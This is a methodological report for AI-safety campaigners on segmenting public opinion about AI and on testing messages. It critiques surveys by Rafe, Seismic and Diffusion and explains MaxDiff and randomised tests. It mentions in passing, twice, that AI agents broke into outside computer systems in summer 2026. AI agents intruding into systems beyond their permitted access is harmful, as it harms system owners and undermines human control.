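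These checks are good evidence that the four classes don't depend on one odd question or an unlucky starting point. But they don't help decide whether the classes are different types of respondent or only different degrees of worry, because degrees of worry would reappear just as reliably. A better test would be to fit a model with one continuous scale of worry and compare its BIC with that of the four-class model.

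A campaign can run an even simpler test by comparing the classes with a total score. It can score each of the six answers about harms from 1 to 5 and add them up, which gives every respondent a total between 6 and 30. If the classes don't predict who writes to a legislator any better than this total does, the campaign can use the total instead, and it has less reason to write different messages for each class. Concerned Pragmatists and Extreme Alarm together make up 72% of adults, and almost equal shares of the two classes (65% and 67%, respectively) worry that regulation won't go far enough, so that result doesn't suggest offering them different policies.

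### What the nine questions left out

None of the nine questions mentioned extinction or loss of control. The 29.1% in Extreme Alarm are extremely worried about impersonation, privacy and the other harms on the list. They may not be the same people as the third of adults who, in October 2026, saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. A person who feared extinction but cared little about biased hiring software could easily be among the Moderate Skeptics.

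The same survey did include a question that comes closer. Pew Research Center found that 35% of adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years, while 18% thought it not too likely or not at all likely. Rafe and colleagues didn't use this question to form their classes. "Major harm" could mean anything from widespread fraud to extinction, but comparing the four classes' answers would be an easy first step.

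The classes also provide little information about who wants regulation. Rafe and colleagues measured the association between each pair of questions on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Pairs of harm questions scored 0.33 to 0.45, but pairing the regulation question with a harm question gave only 0.09 to 0.17. Because six of the nine questions were closely related, the classes were bound to reflect general worry more than views on policy.

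### Why demographic lists are a poor way to find a segment

A campaign that wanted to reach the Extreme Alarm class might hope to buy a list of people of the right age, sex, race or party. Rafe and colleagues tested how well ten characteristics predict which class a person belongs to, including these four as well as education, income, ideology and region. Their measure was McFadden's pseudo-*R*²:

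pseudo-*R*² = 1 − ℓ(with the characteristics) / ℓ(without them)

It is 0 if the characteristics are useless and 1 if they predict everyone's class perfectly. The result was 0.025.

A campaign that knew only the sizes of the four classes would give each person a 42.8% chance of being a Concerned Pragmatist, a 29.1% chance of being in Extreme Alarm, and so on. The probability it gave to people's actual class would average about 28% (using a geometric mean). Knowing all ten characteristics would raise that average only to about 29%.

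Some differences between demographic groups are still fairly large. Men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, and people aged 65 and over had about half the odds of those aged 30 to 49. But even a real difference may be of little use for targeting. Black adults had 1.4 times the odds of white adults of being in Extreme Alarm rather than Concerned Pragmatists. If white adults were divided among the classes in the national proportions, a campaign that wrote to 1,000 Black adults would reach about 350 members of Extreme Alarm, compared with about 290 in a random mailing of the same size.

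Party doesn't predict a respondent's segment any better. Republicans had 1.2 times the odds of Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm rather than Concerned Pragmatists, but more liberal people were also slightly more likely to be in it, other things being equal. Democrats have since become the more worried party, so even this small difference may have reversed. Rafe and colleagues rightly conclude that campaigns can't rely on demographic targeting. But they also describe Extreme Alarm as disproportionately Black and Republican, which could easily lead a hurried campaigner to target those groups anyway.

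To find out how worried people are, a campaign usually has to ask them. Demographic and geographic data are still useful for other purposes. For example, a senator will want to know whether the people writing to her live in her state, whatever their segment.

### A checklist for a group's own segmentation

1. Choose questions that bear on the decision. A group choosing between a campaign about jobs and one about extinction has to ask about both. It should vary the format of the questions, so that a liking for strong answers doesn't create classes by itself. Asking people to choose between two policies is one way to do this. The guidance that Sorgente and colleagues summarise favours more than five questions and, in several guides, at least 500 respondents. But a few questions that separate people well are worth more than many that don't.

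2. Include willingness to act. With a question about this in the model, the classes can separate worried people who might do something from equally worried people who won't. The group should also offer respondents a draft letter at the end of the survey and keep the results out of the model. It can then count how many people in each class send the letter. If two classes send it at the same rate and want the same policy, the group can merge them.

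3. Replicate the classes on held-out data. Before starting the analysis, the group should set aside a random half of its respondents. It can choose the number of classes using one half, then fit the same number to the other and see whether similar classes appear in similar proportions. Even if they do, it should repeat the survey after any event that might have changed people's minds. The four classes here date from two years before AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

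4. Correct for misclassification. Suppose 20% of Extreme Alarm and 5% of Concerned Pragmatists send the letter, but one person in ten in each assigned class really belongs to the other. The group would observe rates of 18.5% and 6.5%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 12. If it knows the error rate, it can work backwards to the true figures. Rafe and colleagues did this for their driving results with the Bolck–Croon–Hagenaars method, which applies the same kind of arithmetic to all four classes at once.

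5. Build a short questionnaire that assigns new people to segments. Few people will answer nine questions on a doorstep or a newsletter sign-up page. There are 126 ways to choose four questions out of nine, and a computer can try them all to find the set that most often gives the same class as the full survey. The group should measure the accuracy of that set on the held-out half, and send its general message to anyone whose class is unclear. It also needs to adjust the class shares for each audience. Suppose the woman in the earlier example had come from a newsletter list with 60% of its readers in Extreme Alarm, 30% in Concerned Pragmatists and 5% in each of the other classes. The same three answers would then give her a 63% chance of being in Extreme Alarm, up from 36%, and the group should send her a different message.

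## The segments that studies have found

Climate research offers a well-known model for sorting the public by its views on AI. In autumn 2008, a team led from Yale and George Mason universities surveyed 2,164 US adults, drawn from a probability panel, about global warming. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) sorts them into six segments, which the team calls Global Warming's Six Americas.

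| Segment | Share in 2008 | Outlook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed | 18% | Convinced of the threat and already changing their own habits |
| Concerned | 33% | Convinced of the threat, but less involved |
| Cautious | 19% | Think there is a problem, but feel no urgency |
| Disengaged | 12% | Have hardly thought about it |
| Doubtful | 11% | Divided on whether warming is happening |
| Dismissive | 7% | Sure there is no threat, and actively opposed to doing anything |

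The questionnaire took 50 minutes, so people answered it in two sittings. Maibach and colleagues used 36 of the 306 variables they measured. These variables covered what people believed about warming, how involved they were in the issue, what they did about it and what they wanted governments, companies and citizens to do. The researchers ran a latent class analysis with five, six and seven classes. Seven classes fitted the data slightly better, but they chose six because those were easier to interpret.

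The team tested whether the segments were useful by predicting who supported nine specific climate policies, such as a higher petrol tax. A person's segment explained 41% of the variation in support. Political ideology explained 12%, and age, income, sex and other demographic traits together explained 1%. Some of the 41% came from predicting people's answers from their answers to similar questions, because the 36 questions already covered how much the US should do about warming. The segments would probably still have predicted support better than demographic traits without this overlap, because demographic traits explained so little.

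Other researchers can sort new people into the same six segments with a shorter questionnaire. A 15-question version gave the same segment as the full analysis for 84% of the original respondents, though for only 60% of the Doubtful. It would probably do a little worse on new people, since the team built it from these respondents' answers. A newer four-question version makes it cheap to recruit from one segment. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) screened 2,725 people on Prolific and invited back only the 1,997 who were Alarmed. So many were Alarmed because the researchers had advertised the screening only to people who were already very concerned about the environment.

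### Dividing the most worried group

Maibach and colleagues recommended that organisations target the Alarmed if they wanted people to press for new policies. But only about one in four of the Alarmed had contacted an elected official about global warming in the previous year. They were much more likely to reward or punish companies through what they bought.

Goldberg and colleagues later divided the Alarmed by whether they act. *Closing the concern-action gap through relational climate conversations* (Fine, 2022) gives their results as shares of the US population. The active Alarmed, who take intensive action, made up 8%. The willing Alarmed, who rarely act but say they would, made up 11%. The inactive Alarmed, who aren't sure they would act, made up 5%. So two-thirds of the people most worried about the climate were not active, and most of those said they were willing to do more.

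Fine also surveyed climate activists about whom they most wanted to talk to, and 77% prioritized people who weren't sure what to think, while only 32% prioritized people who were very concerned. If AI campaigners have the same preference, they may spend their time on undecided people instead of recruiting willing supporters.

The six segments appear in some countries but not others. *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* reports the same six in Australia. In Canada, *The Five Canadas of Climate Change* reports no Cautious segment and a much larger Concerned segment, at 45%. An advocacy group shouldn't assume that segments from the US will fit its own country.

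### Seismic's survey in five countries

The most ambitious AI segmentation comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Seismic staff and two outside authors, describes the method. Respondents saw fifteen pairs of opposed statements, designed to be polarising, and moved a slider towards the one they agreed with more.

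Seismic first simplified the answers with principal component analysis, which combines overlapping questions into fewer scores. Suppose one slider asks about AI and jobs and another about AI and wages, and the answers have a correlation of 0.6. The method replaces the two answers with their sum and their difference. The sum accounts for 80% of the variation between people, because most people who worry about jobs also worry about wages. The difference accounts for the other 20%, so a researcher could drop it and lose fairly little.

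The first principal component of the fifteen slider answers is the weighted sum that varies most from person to person. Each of the other fourteen is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. The weights for each component are an eigenvector of the table of correlations between the questions, and the corresponding eigenvalue divided by 15 is the component's share of the total variation. Seismic's first three components accounted for 49%. If the fifteen answers had been unrelated, any three components would have accounted for 20%, so the sliders overlapped a good deal, but three scores would still miss half of the variation between people.

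Seismic then looked for groups with a Gaussian mixture model, a relative of latent class analysis that works with scores on a continuous scale. The model treats each respondent as a point in space, with one dimension for each component, and treats the public as a set of overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud is densest at its centre and thins out in the shape of a bell curve. The density of people at a point *x* is

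p(*x*) = Σₖ πₖ × N(*x*; μₖ, Σₖ)

πₖ is the share of people in group *k*, μₖ is the centre of the group's cloud, and the matrix Σₖ describes the cloud's width and tilt. N is the bell curve. The computer estimates πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ by expectation-maximisation, as in latent class analysis.

Suppose there is only one component and two groups, each with a standard deviation of 1. The small group has 20% of the public and its centre is at 2. The large group has 80% and its centre is at 0. A man who scores 1.5 is closer to the small group's centre, but the model gives him a 60% chance of belonging to the large group. The large group has four times as many members, so more of the people who score 1.5 come from it. A simpler method called *k*-means uses only distance and would put him in the small group.

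### How firm are the twenty groups?

Seismic used the BIC to choose twenty groups. The paper doesn't give the scores for other numbers of groups, so readers can't tell whether twenty was clearly better than, say, twelve. The BIC can also favour too many groups when the answers within a group don't follow a bell curve. People often leave a slider in the middle or drag it to one end, so the model may fit several bell curves to one lopsided group.

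The paper also doesn't say how many components Seismic fed into the model. The model would have had 199 numbers to estimate with only the first three components, but 2,719 with all fifteen, or about one for every four respondents. Using all fifteen would also have made the principal component analysis pointless in principle, because a mixture model with clouds of any width and tilt finds the same groups from the components as from the original answers.

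Twenty segments in a sample of 10,000 average 500 members each, or about 100 per country. Even before weighting, a result for one segment in one country would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. A British campaign would therefore learn very little about how many of a segment's British members had signed a petition.

### The five groups Seismic singled out

The Seismic Foundation picked out five of the twenty groups because they were more worried about some aspect of AI, or more likely to think it threatened their jobs, and were also more inclined to civic action. The press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) lists them as Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. It calls all five politically engaged but doesn't describe them individually. The later paper focuses on the two it ranks as the highest priorities,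 and renames the Globalist Guardians the World Guardians.

Seismic estimates that there are 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites across the five countries. They tend to be highly educated and have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. They follow international news and join protests much more often than the average person in their country. They use AI a lot and are more willing than most people to let it manage their money or mentor their children. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.

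In focus groups, these people connected AI with a wider feeling that they had lost control, and some were angry about who would profit. "Somebody has to be the have-nots for there to be the haves," said a respondent from Florida. Another, from Illinois, complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only dollar signs. Participants also worried about misinformation, biased systems and AI's effect on children, and wanted to keep human judgement and empathy in decisions.

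The 31.2 million World Guardians are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They prefer traditional television news, vote at high rates and sign petitions. Most don't feel AI threatens their own jobs, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that it will make life harder for future generations. They worry about AI making decisions in war (57%) and politics (54%), and expect it to worsen existing problems, especially climate change. They tend to distrust AI developers, and 60% think there is too little regulation, the highest share of any segment.

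The paper seems to treat it as a sign of unusual concern that 49% of World Guardians worry about AI replacing human relationships, but the press release gives 60% for the public as a whole. Either the questions differed or World Guardians worry about this less than other people do. A campaign about chatbots and loneliness should find out which is true before choosing World Guardians as its audience.

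The focus groups also give reason to be cautious about Tech-Positive Urbanites. Participants who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. People like this may protest about other issues but respond to AI by taking a course. But participants repeatedly brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, two US teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Seismic's separate message test also found that jobs and children were the strongest themes, but it didn't measure whether anyone in these two segments went on to act.

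### Would the same groups appear again?

Since Seismic chose the five groups partly for their high scores, some of those scores were probably high by luck and would fall in a new survey, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose Seismic surveyed 500 people in each of the twenty groups, and the true rate of civic action was 20% in every group. Because of sampling error, the five highest-scoring groups would average about 22%, then fall back to about 20% in a second survey. In a single country, with 100 people surveyed per group, the top five would average about 25% the first time.

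A two-point error is too small to explain differences as large as those Seismic reports, such as Tech-Positive Urbanites protesting "much more often" than average. A more serious possibility is that a new survey would produce different groups, for example by splitting the World Guardians in two or merging them with another group. Seismic could check whether the same groups appear in held-out data, but the paper reports no such test.

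The population estimates are less precise than they seem, too. The five countries have roughly 470 million adults, so 20.2 million is about 4% of them. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a margin of about 2 million people, and uncertainty about who belongs to the group would widen it. An advocacy group can reasonably conclude that some politically active people use AI heavily and fear for their jobs, but it has much less reason to plan a budget around the 20.2 million figure.

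### Perceived risks and benefits in 2020

*Whose AI?* (Bao and colleagues, 2022) found five segments when it grouped people by how large they thought AI's risks and benefits were. The data came from the US in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

| Segment | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Negative (more risk than benefit) | 33.3% |
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 28.5% |
| Tepid | 24.0% |
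| Ambiguous (moderate risk and moderate benefit) | 7.5% |
| Indifferent (low risk and low benefit) | 6.6% |

None of the five segments consists of enthusiasts. The ambivalent are the most interesting segment for an advocacy group, because a single scale from "opposed" to "in favour" would put them in the middle with the indifferent. Someone who expects AI both to cure diseases and to cause disasters could be receptive to a campaign for safety testing, while someone who expects neither has little reason to listen. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that, after the arrival of chatbots, US adults still had mixed views about what AI would bring.

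### The UK AI Compass

The UK has the most detailed recent segmentation. Diffusion's *UK Compass* (2026), inspired by the Six Americas, draws on a YouGov survey of 2,911 people in December 2025 and five focus groups. Diffusion had tried its approach earlier for the *California AI Compass*, surveying 1,400 Californians in spring 2025 and grouping them using factor analysis and cluster analysis.

Diffusion sorted Britons into six "mindsets" based on their concern and excitement about AI, their trust, whether they thought AI was moving too fast, and who they thought would gain from it.

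| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI's future | Have used an AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 31% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 52% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 81% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 82% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 83% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 44% |

The three mindsets with the highest levels of concern contain very different people. Alarmed Populists are mostly women and often over 55, and only 3% trust the government to control AI. Pragmatic Sceptics are the most middle-class mindset, and 40% intended to vote Green. Two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists are 55 or older, and few think about AI much. Jeff, a retiree whom Diffusion quotes to illustrate this mindset, said he was glad to be the age he was. Rashid, another retiree, compared AI to a god that could destroy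 society. A poll that measured only concern could easily have counted the two men as equally worried.

Diffusion concludes that knowing about AI doesn't make people less worried and may make them more so, but its own figures don't support this well. Weighted by size, 52% of people in the three mindsets that use AI most are concerned, compared with 84% in the other three. Among people who have used AI, 31% are excited about its future, compared with 11% of those who haven't. This doesn't prove that using AI reassures people, because enthusiasts are more likely to try it, and older people are more worried and less likely to use it. The Pragmatic Sceptics are evidence only for the weaker claim that many people use AI heavily and still worry about it.

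Diffusion also reports that the mindsets predict people's policy views better than any single demographic trait. This is plausible but has the same weakness as the check on the Six Americas. Diffusion used a question about the speed of AI to form the mindsets, and people who think AI is moving too fast will obviously be more likely to want rules that slow it down.

Survey respondents heard five policy messages and rated from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 100, how persuasive each one was. According to Diffusion, the best messages named who was responsible, what harm would follow and what should be done about it. Hopeful messages that named no culprit or plan did well while people were listening, but lost their appeal on reflection and divided people by party. Pragmatic Sceptics and Alarmed Populists responded most strongly to the messages that named a culprit and a remedy. Only Market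 Optimists preferred the industry's message.

With only five messages, it is hard to know why some did better. They differed in subject as well as structure, so a message that named a culprit might have been rated higher because people cared more about its subject. Diffusion would have to test the same message with and without the culprit to isolate the effect of naming one. The ratings also don't show whether anybody would write to a Member of Parliament.

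### Comparing the studies

The table below includes the four classes that Rafe and colleagues found in Pew data. The last column gives the size of the most worried segment, and its combined size with a second worried segment.

| Study | Country and date | Questions | Method | Groups | Highly worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maibach and colleagues (climate) | US, autumn 2008 | 36 on beliefs, involvement, behaviour and policy | Latent class analysis | 6 | 18%; 51% with the Concerned |
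| Bao and colleagues | US, 2020 | Perceived risks and benefits | Latent class analysis | 5 | 33%; 62% with the ambivalent |
| Rafe and colleagues | US, August 2024 | 9 on harms, trust and regulation | Latent class analysis | 4 | 29%; 72% with Concerned Pragmatists |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Five countries, June 2025 | 15 sliders between opposed statements | Principal components, then Gaussian mixture | 20 | No overall figure |
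| Diffusion | UK, December 2025 | Concern, excitement, trust, speed and fairness | Factor and cluster analysis | 6 | 20%; 36% with Pragmatic Sceptics |

The number of groups ranges from four to twenty, except in the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), which reports only two. These numbers depend at least as much on the researchers' choices as on the public's opinions.

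Pure enthusiasts are rare in every AI study that reports the size of its groups. Even among the UK's Market Optimists, only 58% are excited about AI's future, and they make up about 9% of all UK adults. Studies also repeatedly find a substantial minority who worry about AI and use it heavily, such as the Pragmatic Sceptics and Tech-Positive Urbanites. A campaign that told its supporters to boycott chatbots could lose many of these people.

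Seismic's survey and Diffusion's both found distrust of the people who build and profit from AI. In the five countries, 42% thought developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. In the UK, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, a view that prevailed in five of the six mindsets. Asked who would gain, a participant named Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Support for regulation is similarly widespread, and most Market Optimists favour stronger government powers over AI. A British campaign may therefore need to vary its arguments between mindsets more than its demands.

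The studies differ on whether the most worried people are politically active. The groups Seismic chose are politically active, but Seismic chose them for that reason. The UK's Disengaged Traditionalists are very concerned but hardly engaged with the issue. They are the largest mindset group, so a campaign that assumed worried people were ready to act would be wrong about a large part of the British public.

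### Why names and dates matter

Seismic's Anxious Alarmists, Diffusion's Alarmed Populists, Rafe and colleagues' Extreme Alarm and the climate researchers' Alarmed aren't necessarily the same kind of person, despite their similar names. The climate researchers defined the Alarmed partly by what they do, while Rafe and colleagues defined Extreme Alarm by how severely people rated six harms. Alarmed Populists have almost no trust in the government's ability to control AI, but Rafe and colleagues didn't measure that trust.

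Segments with similar descriptions can also contain different people. Pragmatic Sceptics and Tech-Positive Urbanites are both educated, politically engaged, heavy users of AI who worry about it. But Pragmatic Sceptics make up 16% of British adults, and Tech-Positive Urbanites make up about 4% of adults across the five countries. The British group may include most of the UK's Tech-Positive Urbanites along with many other people, or the two groups may barely overlap. Finding out would require asking the same people both sets of questions and counting how many fall into both groups.

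All of these AI studies also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The climate segments show how much events can matter. The Alarmed made up 18% of US adults in 2008, but only 13% and 14% in two later surveys conducted within a month of each other. Because the later surveys agreed so closely, the drop was probably real. Maibach and colleagues suspected it was caused by the recession, the publication of climate scientists' stolen emails and industry-funded denial. *Increasing belief but issue fatigue* compared Australian segments from 2011 and 2016 and found that a segment can become more convinced and less interested at the same time.

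The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast hardly changed between February and September 2026, so the worried segments may not have grown much. But people could have moved between them, for example from worrying mainly about jobs to worrying mainly about control. To detect this, researchers have to ask new people the original questions and sort them by the original rules. If they rerun the analysis instead, the segments themselves may change, making it impossible to tell whether opinion has changed. Maibach and colleagues published their rules and the code to apply them. To sort people into Seismic's segments, a campaign would need the centre, width and tilt of all twenty clouds, which Seismic's paper doesn't include.

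## Testing which messages work, and for whom

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to talk to the public about human extinction or about harms such as job losses. To settle this, they have to show people actual messages and compare the results. Polls about worry aren't enough, because the harm that worries people most may not be the one that makes them write to a legislator.

### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

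MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) is a test in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues ran one for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 US respondents. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so they saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

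The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared about 3,540 times. Suppose people picked a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 530 times. Its score would be (1,240 − 530) / 3,540, or +0.20. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as the most compelling a quarter of the time and as the least compelling equally often, so its score would be zero.

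MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message from 1 to 10 because it requires them to choose between messages. Some people would rate every message an 8, and a campaign can't learn from those ratings which messages they prefer.

Jobs came first in the October test and children came second. Existential risk came last. The results also differed somewhat between groups.

| Group | Result |
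| --- | --- |
| People aged 65 and over with adult children | The strongest response to messages about jobs and children |
| People without children | Children still ranked second |
| Women | A stronger response than men to messages about children |
| Ages 25 to 34 | Most responsive to inequality |
| Ages 35 to 44 | More attentive to mental health |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | The main groups that responded to weapons of mass destruction |
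| Ages 18 to 24 | Existential risk ranked fourth of six |

### Did existential risk really fail?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, existential risk was the worst or second-worst performing theme for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that it was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. People aged 18 to 24 make up about an eighth of US adults, so the sample probably included only about 130 of them, and the fourth place could be due to chance. Still, the abstract's claim isn't a good enough reason for a campaign that recruits on university campuses to rule out the theme.

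Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero. One strong message might similarly have raised the average for existential risk. The 1,063 respondents make the scores of these 18 messages fairly precise, but three messages can't represent everything one could say about extinction.

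A more basic problem is that MaxDiff only compares messages with each other. Every question has one winner and one loser, so the messages' scores average zero, and some must be negative even if every message would persuade people to act. Suppose 40 in 1,000 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 38 after reading about extinction and 5 after reading nothing. Both messages would work very well, but if nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, it would win nearly every comparison and the extinction message would look ineffective.

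An average score, like average concern, can hide the people a campaign most needs. If 15% of people always picked an extinction message as the most compelling and 60% always picked it as the least compelling, its score would be −0.45. The message would be a terrible choice for a referendum campaign, but the 15% might supply all the volunteers a group needs.

The Seismic Foundation was campaigning on everyday harms before it ran the test. The low score for existential risk is probably still real, but the campaign may help explain why the abstract makes broader claims than the results support.

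### The psychological argument

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why extinction messages should fail: people avoid thoughts of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives.

The argument about death relies on terror management theory, the idea that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview. In a typical experiment, half of the participants write about their own death and half about something else unpleasant, then everyone rates essays that praise or criticise their country. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder and people's responses, which is fairly large for social psychology. But *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues,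 2022) repeated one of the classic experiments at 21 laboratories, with about 2,200 participants, and found no effect, whether or not experts on the theory had advised the laboratory. Supporters of the theory replied that an effect appeared once they left out the laboratories with the smallest samples. The question is still open, but that makes the theory an unreliable basis for a campaign strategy.

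Even if the theory is right, an experiment on how people rate patriotic essays is weak evidence about whether they ignore a warning. Research on frightening messages is more relevant, and it suggests that people do respond to them. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with a total of about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put about 61% of those who saw such a message above the average of those who didn't. The effect was larger when the message also described what people could do, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired. Most of these messages were about health, however, and people have more control over habits such as smoking than over AI.

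People do tend to underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as large after three years, but someone who expects the first four months' gain to repeat would predict only 10 times. This bias can't easily explain why one theme beats the other, though, because it would weaken a message about jobs just as much. AI's future effect on jobs also depends on how fast AI improves.

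Lack of personal reference is the most plausible of the three reasons. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and most people know somebody who has lost a job, while nobody has seen an AI take over a country. However, this predicts that extinction messages will do better once there are examples, so it is a poor reason to avoid the subject permanently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that any of the three reasons applies to messages about AI.

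Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after well-publicised expert warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" surged after news of teenagers' deaths. But people search for news they have just heard about, and a surge in searches may not lead to action.

### The case for talking about extinction plainly

Some of the most active advocacy groups do the opposite of what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI also leads with extinction, and so does ControlAI when it briefs lawmakers.

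Their case rests partly on the policy they want, which is a halt to the most powerful systems. Somebody who hears only about job losses may ask for retraining schemes, and will have little reason to support a halt. They also have a reason based on trust. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that people judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust, so worried people should tell friends, family and colleagues candidly what they fear. In this view, opinion about AI is flexible, and people lack a sense that the issue is urgent. A message test would miss most of the benefit of these conversations, because it measures only how one reader responds to one text from a stranger. A candid conversation may also make it easier for the listener to raise the subject with someone else.

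A MaxDiff score also doesn't measure the risk of being dishonest about what worries a group. If its staff mainly fear extinction but publicly talk only about children and chatbots, a journalist who finds out could make everything they say afterward look like a tactic.

The best evidence that talking plainly about extinction risk can persuade politicians is that 112 UK lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, accepts that this approach works in Parliament and objects only to using the same message to build public pressure.

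The post's comparison of protests is less convincing. It contrasts PauseAI's 300-person London march in February 2026 with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed. But marching takes far more effort than signing. The march was also a poor test of the extinction message, because PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies on AI. Transformer found protesters there who mainly objected to frivolous uses of AI or feared its effect on people's ability to think. The march could equally count as evidence for mixed messages, since a PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen people.

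The post also says, citing Seismic, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Seismic staff helped write, describes this concern as steady at around 60% in various polls. The fall may come from comparing two differently worded questions.

Several experiments have found that reading about extinction makes people more concerned about it. The best are by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who studied 10,800 people in the UK and the US. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), existential-risk narratives raised participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about current harms.

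The other studies are weaker. For the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, Georgiadis (2023) asked Americans and Dutch people for the most likely causes of extinction, before and after showing them articles or videos about extinction from AI. More people named AI afterwards, but the material had just put AI in their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares people's views before and after a discussion at a Harvard book talk that March, but people who go to a talk on this subject aren't typical of the public.

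Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. The texts covered expert warnings, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story about gradual loss of control. After an average of three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned. The study had no control group, and the survey asked people how the text had affected them, which invites polite answers. In addition, the first 20 participants were Wilson's friends and family.

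The four readings didn't differ significantly. The story about gradual loss of control did best and the text about literal goals did worst, but with about 25 readers each, the difference could easily be chance. Wilson cites an effect size (Cohen's *f* of 0.228) as evidence that the readings moderately increased concern. This number measures how much the four groups differed from each other, so it doesn't show whether reading anything had an effect.

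This is consistent with the MaxDiff result, because a message can make people more worried about extinction and still be the one they find least compelling. Neither finding shows which message leads to more action. A group needs to run a randomised message test to learn that.

### How to run a randomised message test

A randomised message test assigns people by chance to see different messages, or none, and compares their later attitudes or actions. A group that wants to compare a text about jobs with one about extinction should recruit one sample and have the survey software randomly show each person one of three texts of equal length: jobs, extinction, or an unrelated topic such as gardening. The gardening text is the baseline. Without it, the group could learn that the jobs text worked better than the extinction text, but not whether either worked better than no message.

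After the text, everyone answers the same questions and gets the same chance to act, for example by signing a real petition. The group should count everybody it assigned to a text, including those who stopped halfway. Otherwise, if the least interested readers quit the extinction text, the remaining readers would make it look more persuasive than it was. The group should also contact people again a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within minutes is of little use.

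The group should publish its main question and planned analysis in advance (preregistration). If it compares 11 useless messages with a control text, using the usual 5% threshold for each, there is about a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) that at least one will appear to work. If the group could choose its main question after seeing the results, it could easily report only that message.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If a share *p*₁ of the control group and *p*₂ of the message group support a policy, then each group needs about

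*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 people per group, or 3,120 in all for one message and a control text. The group size is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4975 / 0.0025, where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of 5 points.

Finding out whether a message works better in one segment than in another takes a much larger sample than finding out whether it works overall. Suppose two segments each make up half the public, and the group wants to detect a 5-point difference between the message's effects in them. Each segment has only half the sample, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the test needs four times as many people as a test for a 5-point effect on the whole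 public.

| What the group wants to detect | People needed |
| --- | --- |
| A 5-point effect on the whole public | 3,120 |
| A 5-point difference in effect between two equal halves of the public | 12,500 |
| The same difference between Extreme Alarm and Concerned Pragmatists, the two largest classes of Rafe and colleagues | 18,100 |
| A 2.5-point difference in effect between two equal halves | 50,200 |

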